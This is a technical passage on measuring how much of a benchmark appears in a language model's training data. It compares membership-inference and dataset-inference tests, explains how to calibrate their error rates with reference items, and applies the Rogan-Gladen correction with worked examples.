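| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The loss over all ten words is 2.64. With K at 20%, the score uses only the two least probable words, "Orrin" and "lighthouse":

(6.91 + 4.61) / 2 = 5.76

Suppose that training on the item raises the probability of "Orrin" from 0.001 to 0.05 and changes nothing else. The loss falls by 15%, to 2.24, and the Min-K% score falls by 34%, to 3.80. The change is easier to see in the Min-K% score because that score leaves out the eight or so predictable words.

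A later version, Min-K%++, adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each point. A probability of 0.05 is high where thousands of names could follow, but low where the model gave 90% to some other word. The score for each token is

*z* = (log *p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of log *p* over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by their probabilities. The investigator averages *z* over the lowest K% of tokens and flags the item if the average is high. This requires the probability of every possible next token, which in practice usually means having the model's weights.

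Another approach is to compare the tested model's loss on an item with that of a reference model whose training data is known, and to flag the item if the tested model's loss is lower. For example, if a reference model that was not trained on the lighthouse question has a loss of 2.50 on it, the question is flagged because the tested model's loss is 2.24. The comparison allows for the difficulty of the text, but the two models need to be of similar ability, because a stronger model will have a lower loss than a weak one on almost everything.

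### How well probability tests work on pretraining data

In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues tested these scores on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, comes with a matching set of texts left out of training. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.5, no better than guessing, and it ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across random selections of texts. Other scores worked on some kinds of text and failed on others. Earlier studies had reported much higher accuracy, largely because their members and non-members came from different periods. Michael Duan and others independently reached the same conclusion in 2024.

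That left open whether better tests would succeed. The strongest candidate was LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which uses many reference models. About half of them have a given text in their training data and half do not, so the investigator can see what losses to expect in each case. The score is

Λ = *p*(observed loss | member) / *p*(observed loss | non-member)

A value above 1 means that the tested model's loss is more typical of models trained on the text.

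Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to test how well LiRA works on pretraining data. When they trained models in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest one. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

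Even the highest-scoring texts were often misclassified. In one experiment, 713 of the top 1,000 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The classification of a particular text could also change with the order of the training data.

Hayes and colleagues had favourable test conditions because they knew the tested model's design and could train the reference models on data from the same source, which an outsider investigating a commercial model cannot do. They therefore regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. Benchmark items with many copies may be easier to detect. When they trained a model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Ten passes over a whole corpus are not the same as ten copies of one item, but the increase is consistent with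 what other experiments have found about repetition.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the gold standard where high confidence is essential, but notes that the need to train hundreds of models limits its use. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that far fewer of the flagged texts are really members when developers have taken standard precautions against overfitting and members are a realistic minority of the texts tested. It recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk. A ranking could help an investigator decide which items to examine first, but it does not provide a cutoff between members and non-members.

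A probability test and a reproduction test may also flag different items. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily the model reproduced it. Among the training texts that LiRA correctly identified in its top 1,000, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Which models give probabilities

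Anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate all of these scores, though training reference models adds a cost. Closed models provide much less information. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude returned only text. Chang and colleagues could not get word probabilities for OpenAI's ChatGPT or GPT-4 in 2023, but by the time Rosenblat and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI provided the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Investigators should check what a provider offers for the exact model they plan to test.

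A list of the 20 most probable tokens covers the model's reply, but a loss calculation needs the probabilities of the tokens in the benchmark item. An investigator could send increasingly long prefixes of the item and look for the true next token in the list each time, which would take about 200 requests for a 200-token item. However, the list would often omit improbable tokens, which are the ones Min-K% uses.

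### Testing a whole set at once

Dataset inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular dataset. It relies on the fact that a signal too weak to classify one item can still be convincing when added up over hundreds. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the investigator needs the suspect set and a second set of similar texts that the model cannot have seen. The investigator computes 52 membership scores for each text, uses half of the texts to find which scores best separate the two sets, and then runs a statistical test comparing the sets on the other half. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not been trained on the suspect set.

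Maini and colleagues tried this on 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 texts from each set for the final test. The p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for all 20. It was never below 0.1 when they compared two groups of unseen texts, although chance alone would produce about two such results in 20 comparisons. For a benchmark, the unseen set would have to be unpublished items written in the same way as the published ones, which only the benchmark's creators are likely to have. The method also requires the model's loss on each text.

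Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to do without an unseen set. If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to give the published order a higher probability than any other. A model that has memorised part of the file does. The simplest version of the test shuffles the items *m* times and calculates

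p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

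They checked the method by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The method easily detected every set with at least ten copies, and sometimes one with only two. They then applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

The item-order test protects against false positives better than any other test here because its error rate follows from the mathematics. That protection depends on the published order being arbitrary. SQuAD has several questions in a row about the same passage, so any competent model would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. The test misses items that reached the corpus separately or in a different order, so it could fail to detect a benchmark completely covered by scattered web pages. The investigator also needs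 the probability of a long text of their own choosing, which few closed models provide.

### Whole-set tests that use only text

Two newer methods do not use probabilities. In one, Zhou and colleagues fine-tune several reference models on the suspect dataset, keep untouched copies of the same models, and check which group the tested model's replies resemble more. They explain that counting matching replies would not be enough. On 1,506 information-retrieval questions, GPT-3.5 gave replies very close to the dataset's own answers 263 times before fine-tuning on the dataset and only 290 times after. The difference was much clearer on 2,136 classification questions, where matches rose from 168 to 869.

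The method was accurate in most of their experiments, but it failed when the developer had used fewer than half of the dataset's samples. Zhou and colleagues consider such cases unsuitable for dataset inference, but they are ordinary in a coverage study. In the example of 120 items out of 500, coverage is 24%.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, fine-tune the tested model on part of the suspect set and measure how much its completions of the remaining texts change. They do the same with a set that the model cannot have seen. They argue that fine-tuning revives patterns left by the original training, so the completions change more if the dataset was in the corpus. On the smallest Pythia model they tried, with 410 million parameters, the AUC for separating whole datasets, not individual texts, was 0.979. With GPT-3.5,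 the p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in the training data and 0.71 for books that were not. The test cost about $156, but it works only if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Why a yes about a set gives no share

Suppose that being in the corpus shifts a text's score by *δ* on average, and that scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of *σ*. If a share *c* of the set was in the corpus, the average shift across the set is *c* × *δ*. For a set of *n* texts, the statistic that determines the p-value is roughly

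*t* = *c* × *δ* × √*n* / *σ*

With coverage of 24% and *δ* equal to *σ*, 100 texts give a *t* of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.008. With 1,000 texts, *t* rises to 7.6 and the p-value falls to around 10^-14, which is overwhelming evidence even though coverage is still 24%.

Coverage of 96% with a shift a quarter as large would produce the same p-values, because the test responds only to the product of coverage *c* and shift *δ*. To distinguish a few well-memorised items from many faintly memorised ones, an investigator would have to measure *δ* separately, and *δ* depends on the number of copies, the size of the model and everything else that affects memorisation. A negative result is no more informative about the share, since low coverage, weak memorisation or too few texts can each produce one.

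### Why asking the model is not a test

Asking a model whether it was trained on a benchmark is unreliable, because the model has no list of its training documents and produces the answer in the same way as any other reply. If its corpus included many research papers about MMLU, the model could answer yes and describe the benchmark fluently without having been trained on a single question. It could answer no even though the corpus contained every question, if the questions had been copied onto quiz sites without the benchmark's name. The developer may also have trained the model to answer questions about its training data in a particular way.

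Some of the real tests mention training data in their prompts. Chang and colleagues told the model that it had seen each passage, whether or not this was true, and required it to guess a name. The version of DE-COP for single passages asked GPT-3.5 which passage was verbatim from its training data. In both cases the evidence is whether the model gives the right name or picks the right passage, which the investigator can check. The investigator can't check a plain yes or no about whether an item was in the corpus. Such answers could serve as a presence test only if an investigator asked the same question about reference items and found that the model answered yes more often for those that were in its corpus.

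### Choosing a test

Estimating coverage by known-item sampling requires a verdict on each item, which rules out the last four tests in the table. For a closed model that returns only text, the realistic choices are reproduction and recognition. Reproduction of a long, distinctive text rarely flags an absent item but misses most items that are present. Recognition can detect weaker traces but produces many more false positives.

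| Test | Access needed | Output | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an item | Replies | Match or no match for each item | Found 0.74% of Wikipedia passages known to be in OLMo 2's corpus |
| Filling in a hidden word or option | Replies | Right or wrong for each item | GPT-4 got 98% of names in *Alice*, 1.7% in novels by Black authors |
| Picking the original from paraphrases | Replies | Share of correct choices for each item | Average AUC of 0.921 for whole books; scores of 58 to 63 out of 100 for single passages |
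| Loss and Min-K% | Probability of each token in a chosen text | Score for each item | Min-K% AUC near 0.5 on matched Wikipedia text |
| LiRA | The same, plus many reference models | Likelihood ratio for each item | AUC below 0.7 after ordinary training |
| Item order | Probability of a long chosen text | p-value for the set | Detected all sets with ten or more copies |
| Dataset inference | Loss on chosen texts, plus a similar unseen set | p-value for the set | Detected all 20 parts of the Pile |
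| Comparison with fine-tuned reference models | Replies, plus models to fine-tune | Yes or no for the set | Mostly accurate, but failed when the developer used under half of the set |
| Change after fine-tuning | Replies, permission to fine-tune the tested model, and an unseen set | p-value for the set | AUC of 0.979 on a small Pythia model |

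## Measuring how often a test is wrong

An investigator measures a test's error rates on reference items that they independently know to be in the corpus or absent from it. If the test flags 12 of 200 absent items and 70 of 200 present ones, its estimated false-positive rate is 6% and its estimated sensitivity is 35%.

These error rates describe the reference items, and they apply to the benchmark only if the reference items match it in everything that affects the test. Because the corpus is undisclosed, the investigator can't draw items at random from inside and outside it and has to use substitutes, which usually differ from the benchmark in some way that the test can detect.

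### Items known to be absent

Questions written after the developer stopped collecting data are the easiest absent items to find. But the developer's stated cutoff date is not always reliable. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, note that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after its official cutoff. Using only questions written at least several months after the stated cutoff makes their absence more certain, but it also makes them less like the benchmark. They contain newer names, topics and phrases, to which the model assigns lower probability. The test therefore flags fewer of them than it would if they were absent benchmark items, and the measured false-positive rate is too low.

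Unreleased items from the benchmark's own authors can match it much better. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) gives the example of GSM1k, a set of new questions commissioned to resemble the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Its creators matched the share of people who could solve a question, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. Most benchmarks have no such matched set. Leftover items are a poorer substitute, because authors tend to publish their best questions and hold back the clumsy or overly hard ones.

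The third kind of absent item is a fresh rewrite of each benchmark question, which anyone can make. A rewrite keeps the subject and difficulty but changes the wording, which most tests respond to. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) altered passages from the Pythia models' training data and ran the loss test on them, using a threshold that flagged 10% of passages the models had not seen. When they replaced a single token with a random one, the test flagged practically none of the altered passages. When they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, it flagged 2.5% of the scientific papers and 2.3% of the Wikipedia articles. An investigator who relied on such rewrites would estimate the false-positive rate at about 2% when it was really 10%.

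Rewrites can also cause the opposite error. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. A rewrite may therefore be flagged because the original question was in the corpus, and the investigator does not know in advance which originals were there.

### Classifiers that never query the model

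In June 2024, two research groups showed that mismatched reference items had badly distorted evaluations of presence tests. Researchers had been testing their methods on collections assembled after a model's release, with older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. Both groups trained simple classifiers to separate the two sets by their words alone, without using the language model, so the classifiers could succeed only if the texts themselves differed.

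*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) did this for eight collections and beat the best published result on every one. Five of the comparisons are below. The percentages are the share of members flagged at the stated false-positive rate.

| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages on events) | Members flagged at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
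| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members flagged at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | Members flagged at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Members flagged at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text was enough to flag 52.3% of the members. The Project Gutenberg collection uses only books first published between 1850 and 1910, a restriction meant to prevent a similar gap in dates. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to each file, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Even with that text removed, the classifier flagged 16.6% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

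*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports the same fault in six collections. A classifier that only counted words had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.997 on them. On BookMIA, the classifier relied partly on whether a text had "didn't" or "did not". Researchers had used such collections to evaluate at least ten new tests. Duarte and colleagues built their book collection for DE-COP by extending BookMIA. Das and colleagues expected that collection to have the same weakness but did not check, so DE-COP's average AUC of 0.921 on whole books may be too high.

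These results don't prove that the published tests detect no memory, because a test could detect both memory and a difference in date. Maini and colleagues came closer to separating the two by replacing WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia articles that Pythia's developers had held out of training. They kept the newer articles as non-members. Neither set was in the training corpus, but Min-K% still distinguished them with an AUC of 0.7.

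### How far off the false-positive rate can be

Duan and colleagues made the most useful measurement for estimating coverage. They set thresholds using newer texts, as an investigator of a closed model would have to, and then measured the real false-positive rate on unseen texts from the same source and period as the training data. They did this for four probability tests on the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

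| Newer texts used to set the threshold | Real rate when the target was 1% | Real rate when the target was 5% |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers from August 2020 | 3.2% to 4.5% | 12.6% to 13.8% |
| arXiv papers from June 2023 | 5.5% to 9.4% | 14.1% to 22.7% |
| Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards | 7.5% to 10.3% | 17.6% to 24.3% |

The training data's arXiv papers date from before July 2020. Calibrating on texts posted even a month or two later, as in the first row, makes the real rate of false flags 2.5 to 4.5 times the target. Suppose that none of a benchmark's 500 items is in the corpus and the investigator has calibrated the test as in the last row. At the 1% setting, they expect five false flags but get between 38 and 52, so the clean benchmark looks several per cent contaminated.

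Duan and colleagues link the error to phrases shared with the training data. In unseen arXiv papers from the training period, 39.3% of seven-word runs also occurred in the training data. The share was lower in newer papers, at 22.7% for August 2020 and 20.5% for June 2023.

One possible solution is to compare only documents from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the last month of OpenLLaMA's training data with papers from the month after, and their word-counting classifier fell to an AUC of 0.53. But Das and colleagues still found that papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference's template marker. The approach also requires a source that publishes steadily, as arXiv does with more than 10,000 papers a month. Few benchmarks grow like that, and most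 benchmark items are years older than the cutoff.

Filtering can make the absent texts less like the corpus. If researchers discard every text that shares many phrases with the corpus, to be sure the rest are absent from it, they keep the unusual ones. Meeus and colleagues tested the word-counting classifier on a version of the Pile's random split that had been strictly filtered this way. It scored between 0.54 and 0.86, compared with about 0.5 on the unfiltered texts.

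Later work tries to measure the mismatch and subtract it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of spreadsheet-like data, runs the same two sets through a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Only accuracy above the blind model's counts as evidence of training. For a benchmark, an investigator could use a language model released before the benchmark was written. If the benchmark is also more predictable than the reference items for that model, part of the difference has a cause other than the benchmark's presence in the corpus. This check is only partial, since a newer model may be sensitive to differences that don't affect an older one.

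Correcting for differences between the texts by subtraction adds its own error. Braun's detector, which uses a model's internal activations, makes such a correction. In one audit it gave a p-value of 0.0075, which looks like strong evidence. When Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the result was inconclusive.

### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

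Zhang and colleagues argue that even with better matching, membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Their example is a writer trying to convince a judge that a developer trained on the writer's text. A positive test result is convincing only if it would be unlikely for a model trained without that text. Measuring how unlikely would require retraining the model many times without the text, changing nothing else, and counting how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the corpus or the training procedure, and even the developer could hardly afford the repeated training.

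Testing other absent texts on the one existing model gives a rate that can differ from the false-positive rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all retrained models would happen to predict very well, while no model predicts any other absent text well. The false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but the rate measured on the others is zero.

This part of the argument weakens an accusation more than it weakens an estimate of coverage. The estimate depends on the share of the benchmark's absent items that the test flags on this particular model. One oddly predictable item out of 500 changes that share by 0.2 percentage points. An investigator can therefore tolerate individual items like this, as long as they do not present any single flagged item as proven.

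Maini and colleagues suggested using an author's unpublished drafts as absent items. Besides mismatched dates and styles, Zhang and colleagues identify a problem that affects even perfectly matched drafts. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" is just as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the "Leo Osborne" version, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

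A benchmark has the same problem on a smaller scale, because people discuss its published questions in papers and forums but not its unreleased ones. If only a near-verbatim copy of a question counts as presence, such discussion does not count, but it can still raise the question's score. Unreleased questions will then give a false-positive rate that is too low, however carefully they were written.

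### Publishing one version at random

Benchmark creators can avoid most of this by making a random choice before they publish. They write several versions of an item that differ in some arbitrary detail, publish one at random and keep the rest secret. Later, an investigator has the model score all the versions and flags the item if the published one is among the top *k*. If the model's training data does not depend on which version was chosen, each version was equally likely to be the published one, and so

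false-positive rate ≤ *k* / number of versions

For the lighthouse question, the creators could draw the name "Orrin" at random from a list of 100 invented names. If the investigator flags the item only when "Orrin" scores highest, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. Because the draw was random, this limit holds even if some names tend to score higher than others. The investigator doesn't need a separate set of absent items.

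The detail must not spread without the question. If a forum post discusses "the Cape Orrin problem", the model may learn the name without having seen the question, and the formula no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a random string in a web page's code, where people are unlikely to quote it. But someone who copies a benchmark question to another site will usually leave out the hidden string, so the test would miss that copy.

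Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, compare two versions of each item, one published and one withheld, using any membership test that gives a score. If the developer did not use the data, the published version should score higher about half the time. For 500 items that means about 250, and chance would produce 280 or more only about once in 240 tries. The data's owner can check items one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough for a false-detection rate chosen beforehand. Huang, Gong and Reiter tried the procedure on image classifiers and on larger models, including Llama 2. The result is a yes or no for the whole set, so estimating coverage would still require the test's sensitivity.

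None of this can be done for a benchmark that is already public. An alternative version written today could not have been chosen for publication instead, so the published one may score higher for other reasons, such as better wording or years of discussion. Creators are in a better position if they split a single pool of questions at random into a public and a private part. The private questions then match the public ones in date, style and difficulty, although the effect of publication remains. The creators also need to know that nobody sent the private questions to the developer during an evaluation.

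For older benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence without reference items, the reproduction of a long and distinctive text. An investigator can treat the false-positive rate of this test as close to zero, but its sensitivity is very low.

### Items known to be present

When looking for items that are in the corpus, famous texts are the easiest to find. A developer that trained on a large part of the web almost certainly included the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but it included many copies, and models memorise repeated texts far better. The same test on Llama 3.1 70B would have a very different sensitivity if measured with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* than with *Sandman Slim*, though both books were in the model's training data.

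An experiment with CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, isolates how the number of copies of a passage affects detection. Researchers inserted invented passages into its training data 10, 100 or 1,000 times each and kept similar passages out. Meeus and colleagues used both sets to compare tests. The table gives the AUC for Min-K% and for a comparison with a reference model, Llama 2. It also gives the sensitivity each AUC would imply at a false-positive rate of 5% if the scores of present and absent passages followed two bell curves of equal width.

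| Copies | Min-K% AUC | Implied sensitivity | Reference-model AUC | Implied sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.509 | 5% | 0.542 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.547 | 7% | 0.617 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.626 | 12% | 0.704 | 19% |

On texts with ten copies, neither test did better than the word-counting classifier, which had an AUC of 0.543. Suppose an investigator measures a sensitivity of 19% on texts with 1,000 copies and applies it to a benchmark whose 500 items each appear ten times in the corpus. They expect the test to flag about 94 items if the whole benchmark is in the corpus. It flags about 34, so they wrongly conclude that most of the items are absent.

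Choosing present items because a model seems to know them has a similar effect. BookMIA's members were books that earlier work had shown GPT-3 had memorised. A second test will do well on items that a first test picked out, so its sensitivity on them is a poor guide to its sensitivity on ordinary items.

Disclosed sources offer more typical texts. If a developer names a dataset or a dated web snapshot, the investigator can search it for benchmark items or for similar questions. Finding an item there does not guarantee that it survived the developer's filters. Suppose that 60% of such items reached the corpus, that the test's true sensitivity is 50% and that its false-positive rate is 5%. The measured sensitivity will be

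0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

This error makes sensitivity look too low, while famous texts make it look too high. For many closed models, the disclosures are too vague to allow even this.

The remaining option is to measure the test's sensitivity on an open model, one trained on a corpus that can be searched, and use that figure for the model under study. The investigator searches the open corpus for the benchmark's items, sorts them into present and absent, and runs the test on the open model. The present items have the benchmark's style and appear in the corpus a realistic number of times. They may still differ from the absent ones, since questions that circulated longer or more widely are more likely to have been collected.

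Carrying the result over to a closed model is harder to justify. Duan and colleagues found that detection generally improved with model size and repeated passes over the data, and worsened when the developer had removed duplicates. An outsider may know none of this about a closed model. Zhang and colleagues object to carrying over false-positive rates for the same reason. The threshold cannot be carried over either, because a stronger model assigns higher probability to nearly all text. It seems best to set the threshold by testing the closed model on absent items, and to take only the sensitivity from open models. Using several open models of different sizes would give a range, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

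### How detectors do on corpora that anyone can search

When researchers remove the mismatch, most tests do little better than guessing. Duan and colleagues ran five of them on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's own random split. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where the best reached 0.72. The GitHub result is doubtful because Meeus and colleagues' word-counting classifier got 0.68 on the same collection. They also tried more recent tests on a Pythia model with six other kinds of text. SaMIA, which needs only the text a model generates, had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54.

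In *OLMo-Detect*, the most thorough evaluation so far, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public at every stage. For each of nine kinds of text, they collected texts that came from the same source as the training data but were absent from it, rejecting any candidate if 20% or more of its 13-word runs appeared in the full corpus. They then matched these with the training texts closest in vocabulary and length, and in date and quality where they had that information. On average, a word-counting classifier did no better than chance at separating the two sets (AUC 0.50).

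The best detector had an average AUC of 0.68. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a test with that AUC would flag about 16% of the items that were in the corpus at a false-positive rate of 5%. One of the simplest methods, which divides a measure of how improbable the text is under the model by the text's compressed size, did as well as the best detector trained on labelled examples. Trained detectors also did worse on kinds of text they had not been trained on, so an investigator cannot safely train one on Wikipedia articles and use it on exam questions.

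The results varied widely with the kind of text. The simple compression method averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from mid-training, a later stage in which developers use a smaller, selected set of texts. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, since curated mathematics such as GSM8K was much easier to detect than anything else. This is encouraging for work on benchmarks, but the developer had chosen those GSM8K questions for training, and a test question that a web crawler picked up from a forum may be harder to detect.

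Shi and colleagues also built a deliberately mismatched version of their collection. The mismatch changed a detector's AUC by as much as 0.42, enough to make a test that performs no better than chance look almost perfect. It affected every detector that works without labelled examples.

### A checklist for reference items

An investigator can make the following checks before trusting an error rate. The first seven concern how well the reference items match the benchmark, and the last concerns the number of reference items.

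1. **Presence.** Apply the benchmark's definition of presence to the reference items. Search open corpora for near-copies of the supposedly absent ones, since a copy there suggests that a closed corpus may have one too.
2. **Date.** Compare when the texts first became public. Look for years, products and events that appear in only one set.
3. **Source and format.** Use items by the same authors or from the same kind of source, and process both sets identically. Differences in punctuation, spelling or answer layout are enough to mislead a test.
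4. **Difficulty and length.** Compare the share of people who answer correctly, the number of steps and the number of tokens, as the creators of GSM1k did for the first two.
5. **Wording.** Train a classifier to tell benchmark items from absent reference items by their text alone, and try it on items it has not seen. Its AUC should be close to 0.5. With 200 items in each set, chance alone can move the figure by about 0.06 either way. A good average can hide a few giveaway items, so also check how many it identifies at a false-positive rate of 1%.
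6. **Familiarity.** Measure how many short runs of words from each set occur in an open corpus, and run the presence test on a model too old to have seen either set. The two sets should look alike both times.
7. **Copies.** Estimate how many copies of each present item exist online or in open corpora, and report sensitivity separately for rare and common ones. Leave out items chosen because a model could recite them.
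8. **Number.** A false-positive rate of 5% measured on 200 items has a margin of about three percentage points either way. At a true rate of 1%, an investigator would expect only two flags among 200 items, too few to distinguish it from 2%.

Many older benchmarks will fail the checks on date and wording, and investigators will have to report a range of error rates for them instead of a single pair.

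## From the share of flagged items to an estimate of coverage

Suppose a presence test flags 180 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Because the test makes errors, coverage could be well above or below 18%. An investigator who has measured the test's false positive and false negative rates can calculate the coverage that would produce this flagged share.

Let *c* be coverage, *s* the test's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The test flags a share *s* of the items that are present and a share *f* of those that are absent, so the flagged share *a* is

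*a* = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Solving for *c* gives the correction:

coverage = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The spam filter in the opening example had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and it put 12.5% of messages in the spam folder. The formula gives 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%, which was the true share of spam.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way and points out that it fails when sensitivity equals the false-positive rate. In that case the denominator is zero, and the test flags present and absent items equally often, so the flagged share would be the same at any level of coverage.

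In medicine the correction is often small. *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an example from Poland, where the share testing positive for the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* was 16.5% and the corrected figure was 18.6%. A test that missed about 11% of infections and raised no false alarms would need a correction of that size. Presence tests for language models are much less accurate, so the final figure depends far more on the correction.

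### A worked example

Suppose that the test that flagged 180 of the 1,000 items has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Then

coverage = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.371

or about 37%. To check this, take 371 items as present and 629 as absent. The test flags 40% of the first group, which is about 149 items, and 5% of the second, which is about 31, for a total of 180. About one in six of the flagged items is therefore absent from the corpus, and more than 220 of the unflagged items are in it. The formula does not identify any of them.

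Chance in the choice of benchmark and reference items gives the 37% a margin of error. The estimate's approximate variance is

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *c*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*ₛ + (1 − *c*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*_f] / (*s* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of benchmark items tested, *n*ₛ the number of present reference items and *n*_f the number of absent ones. If the investigator knew both error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, and the 95% margin would be

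1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000) / 0.35 = 0.068

or about 7 points either way. If the 1,000 items are the entire benchmark, the margin falls only slightly, to 6 points, because the test's own errors still vary.

If each rate is measured on 200 reference items, the margin grows to 11 points, and the interval runs from 26% to 48%. Testing more benchmark items would help little, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 9 points. Using 1,000 reference items of each kind would reduce the margin from 11 points to 8. Because of the terms *c*² and (1 − *c*)², an error in sensitivity matters most when coverage is high, and an error in the false-positive rate when coverage is low.

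These margins assume that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed also uses this approximation and performs poorly. Three other intervals in the comparison assume that the error rates are known exactly, which would be a worse mistake here. An investigator can instead simulate the uncertainty by drawing thousands of plausible sets of values for *a*, *s* and *f*, calculating coverage for each set, and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

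### What a weak test does to the margin

Halving *s* − *f*, the gap between the two rates, roughly doubles the margin. A sensitivity of 0.40 at a false-positive rate of 0.05 is optimistic for pretraining data. Assuming bell-curve scores, the best detector in *OLMo-Detect* would reach a sensitivity of only about 0.16 at that false-positive rate. With that detector, 1,000 benchmark items and 200 reference items of each kind, the margin at 37% coverage would be 29 percentage points, so the investigator could say only that coverage was between 8% and 66%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 3,800 benchmark items and as many reference items of each kind.

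A looser threshold improves the estimate of coverage. With the same detector, a threshold halfway between the two bell curves would give a sensitivity of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.37. The gap between the rates would grow from 0.11 to 0.26, and the margin would shrink from 29 points to 22. That false-positive rate is too high to justify accusing a developer of using a particular item, so investigators should choose the threshold for estimating coverage separately from any threshold they use to pick out suspicious items.

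Tests for exact reproduction of long passages have the opposite problem. On Wikipedia text, the 50-token test of OLMo 2 had a sensitivity of 0.74% and a false-positive rate cautiously estimated at 0.04%. If the same rates held for a benchmark of 500 items, each flagged item would raise the estimate by about 29 percentage points, from −6% with none to 23% with one and 51% with two.

### When one of the rates is in doubt

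Reference items that do not match the benchmark are often a bigger problem than sampling error. The table shows how the estimate changes with sensitivity when the test flags 180 of 1,000 items and the false-positive rate is 0.05.

| Sensitivity | Estimated coverage | Margin if both rates are exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 100% | ±18 points |
| 0.25 | 65% | ±12 points |
| 0.40 | 37% | ±7 points |
| 0.60 | 24% | ±4 points |
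| 1.00 | 13.7% | ±3 points |

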